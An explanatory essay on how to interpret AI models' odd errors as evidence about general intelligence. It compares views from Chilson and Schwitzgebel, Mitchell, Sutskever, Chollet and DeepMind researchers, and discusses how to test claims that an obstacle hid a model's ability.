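One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. An intelligence is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and bad at others, so general intelligence has many dimensions.

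Ranking every system on one scale requires listing these dimensions and deciding how much each counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such choice is arbitrary, and it can change the ranking. Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 60 at everyday vision, while a person scores 30 and 98. If both count equally, the machine is ahead by 77.5 to 64. If vision counts three times as much, the person is ahead by 81 to about 69, and the scores give no basis for choosing between the two weightings.

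Using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because it favours the tasks people are good at. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Calling a language model unintelligent because it can't function in a desert without power would be as unfair as judging people against dolphins on echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange". A strange intelligence will have gaps in unexpected places, just as people have optical illusions. These illusions might look ridiculous to a being that didn't experience them, but nobody treats them as proof that people lack general intelligence. If intelligence were a single scale, one mistake that no human would make could show that a system was far below the human level, but if it has many dimensions, the mistake shows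 only that the system has a gap.

The argument applies equally to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. Such scores may go along with wider abilities in people, but that relationship may not hold for machines. Calling a model a genius because of its IQ score is therefore the same mistake as dismissing it because it miscounts letters.

Much of this argument is convincing, but some comparisons are possible without agreed weights. If one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher whatever the weights. A single scale also works fairly well for ranking models against each other, as Epoch AI's results suggest, but not for ranking them against people.

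Chilson and Schwitzgebel also state their conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that a foolish error alone does not demonstrate a lack of general intelligence, and their argument supports this. The stronger form is that sceptics can't use a bizarre failure on one task or a small range of tasks as any evidence against general intelligence. This goes too far, since even one failure on an easy question can be some evidence of weakness, as in the earlier example of strong and weak machines.

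### Views that give errors more weight

Mitchell accepts that AI is unlike human intelligence, but she thinks its odd errors reveal general weaknesses in models, which are inconsistent, often fail to recognise when they should be uncertain, and struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. She concludes that whatever internal models of the world they have are not like ours. In The Yale Review, she notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming benchmark questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This suggests that its training data included the earlier questions or their answers.

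A model can also answer questions it has not seen word for word by working from similar questions in its training data. Mitchell's newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. If a model earns a high score this way, a foolish error on an unusual version of a question may be better evidence of its ability than the score is.

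Sutskever, who considers poor generalisation a fundamental problem, compared models with students in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, while another practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks that models resemble the first. On this view, a foolish error shows that a model's impressive results came from very extensive practice.

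Mitchell, Sutskever, Chilson and Schwitzgebel all reject the idea that a high test score proves broad ability. The first two disagree with the others about whether foolish errors are isolated gaps or symptoms of a general weakness. A single error can't settle this, but researchers can compare results on many reworded questions. A model has isolated gaps if the wording matters for only a few kinds of question, and it generalises poorly if small changes lower its scores on most kinds. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4's trouble with uncommon ciphers points to a general weakness, but most of the models that Długosz and colleagues retested on altered arithmetic problems showed no statistically significant change.

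François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, uses tasks that are easy for people to test for general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. A machine can become excellent at a task through enough practice without being intelligent in this sense, so his tests use unfamiliar puzzles that need little prior knowledge. Chollet has said that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

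Foolish errors therefore matter as a group. One task that people find easy and the system fails reveals a gap, but an endless supply of new ones suggests that the system can't adapt as people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that Chollet's test looks only for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, not the reverse. The test is reasonable for human-like generality, but failing it doesn't show that a system is less capable overall. A particular failure can also disappear quickly, as GPT-6 Astra's progress on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

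Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the jaggedness index, say that a system's lowest abilities determine its level. By this rule, excellent mathematics can't make up for a very poor memory. The rule makes sense for someone who wants an AI system to do everything a human employee does, since one weak ability can be enough to make it fail at the job. But it is also an extreme choice of weights, because it ignores everything except the lowest abilities.

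As with the jaggedness index, the result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities, so they have to fix the list before the test. People would get a very low level if the list included calculating pi in their heads. The rule therefore works only with a list based on human abilities, the kind of standard that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject.

These positions imply different evidence:

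| Position | Evidence of great general ability | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Success at many kinds of goal in many environments | Failure across a wide range of them |
| Mitchell | Steady results on reworded questions and in controlled tests | Large drops after changes that shouldn't matter |
| Sutskever | Broad skill after little practice | Excellent test results that don't carry over to other work |
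| Chollet | Nobody can find new tasks that are easy only for people | A steady supply of such tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | The weakest ability reaches the required level | One ability on the list stays far below it |

No entry in the last column is a single foolish answer. Even the strictest position, that of Morris and colleagues, requires measuring an ability, which takes more than one question.

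### When an obstacle becomes an excuse

The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because any failure can be explained away by saying that the model would have succeeded under better conditions. A claim that no result could contradict isn't evidence of ability, so the explanation has to be tested.

Anyone who attributes an error to an obstacle rather than a lack of ability should first name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Someone then has to remove the obstacle and repeat the test. If performance recovers, the model probably had the ability. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and proposing a new obstacle after every failure only postpones the conclusion. Lampinen's explanation meets this standard, because only one of the two groups had received instructions and examples, and supplying examples removed the gap. The output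 limit meets it as an explanation for failures on a tower of 15 discs, but not on one of eight.

Firestone gives an example in which researchers could find no obstacle that might have hidden an ability. Nine image-recognition networks had to learn simple relations between two shapes. They easily learned to judge whether the shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were clear, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Ducklings and bees can do similar tasks, so the task wasn't specially suited to people. Firestone compares these networks to Nim and concludes that they probably lacked the ability, though a better test could still show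 that they had it. The finding applies only to networks of that design.

Removing an obstacle from a test must not supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows how hard this can be to judge. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at analogies such as "if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ", where the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

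Webb and colleagues replied that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require counting positions, which models do badly, and reported that models solved the puzzles when they could write and run code. This result supports their explanation if the code only counts positions, because the model still has to find the analogy itself. If the code does more, it might be solving part of the analogy too. A researcher could check by giving the model each letter's position as a number and leaving the rest to the model. People should get the same help, since they might also improve.

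The car wash question raises a similar problem. Models did better when the unspoken requirement was stated, but the question tested whether they would notice it themselves. The added clause therefore removed the difficulty being tested rather than an unrelated obstacle.

Repeated attempts can mislead in the same way. A model that answers a question correctly once in four tries may have the ability but use it unreliably, or it may have guessed. Someone who answers a two-option question by tossing a coin has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries. A single success is good evidence of competence only when a lucky guess is very unlikely, as with a long proof or an exact number.

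Even a well-tested explanation of an error may not help a user. A model that would read a label correctly with more computation still gives the wrong dose if the product doesn't provide it. Researchers studying what the model has learned should remove obstacles like this before judging it, but a hospital should test the product with every obstacle its staff will face.
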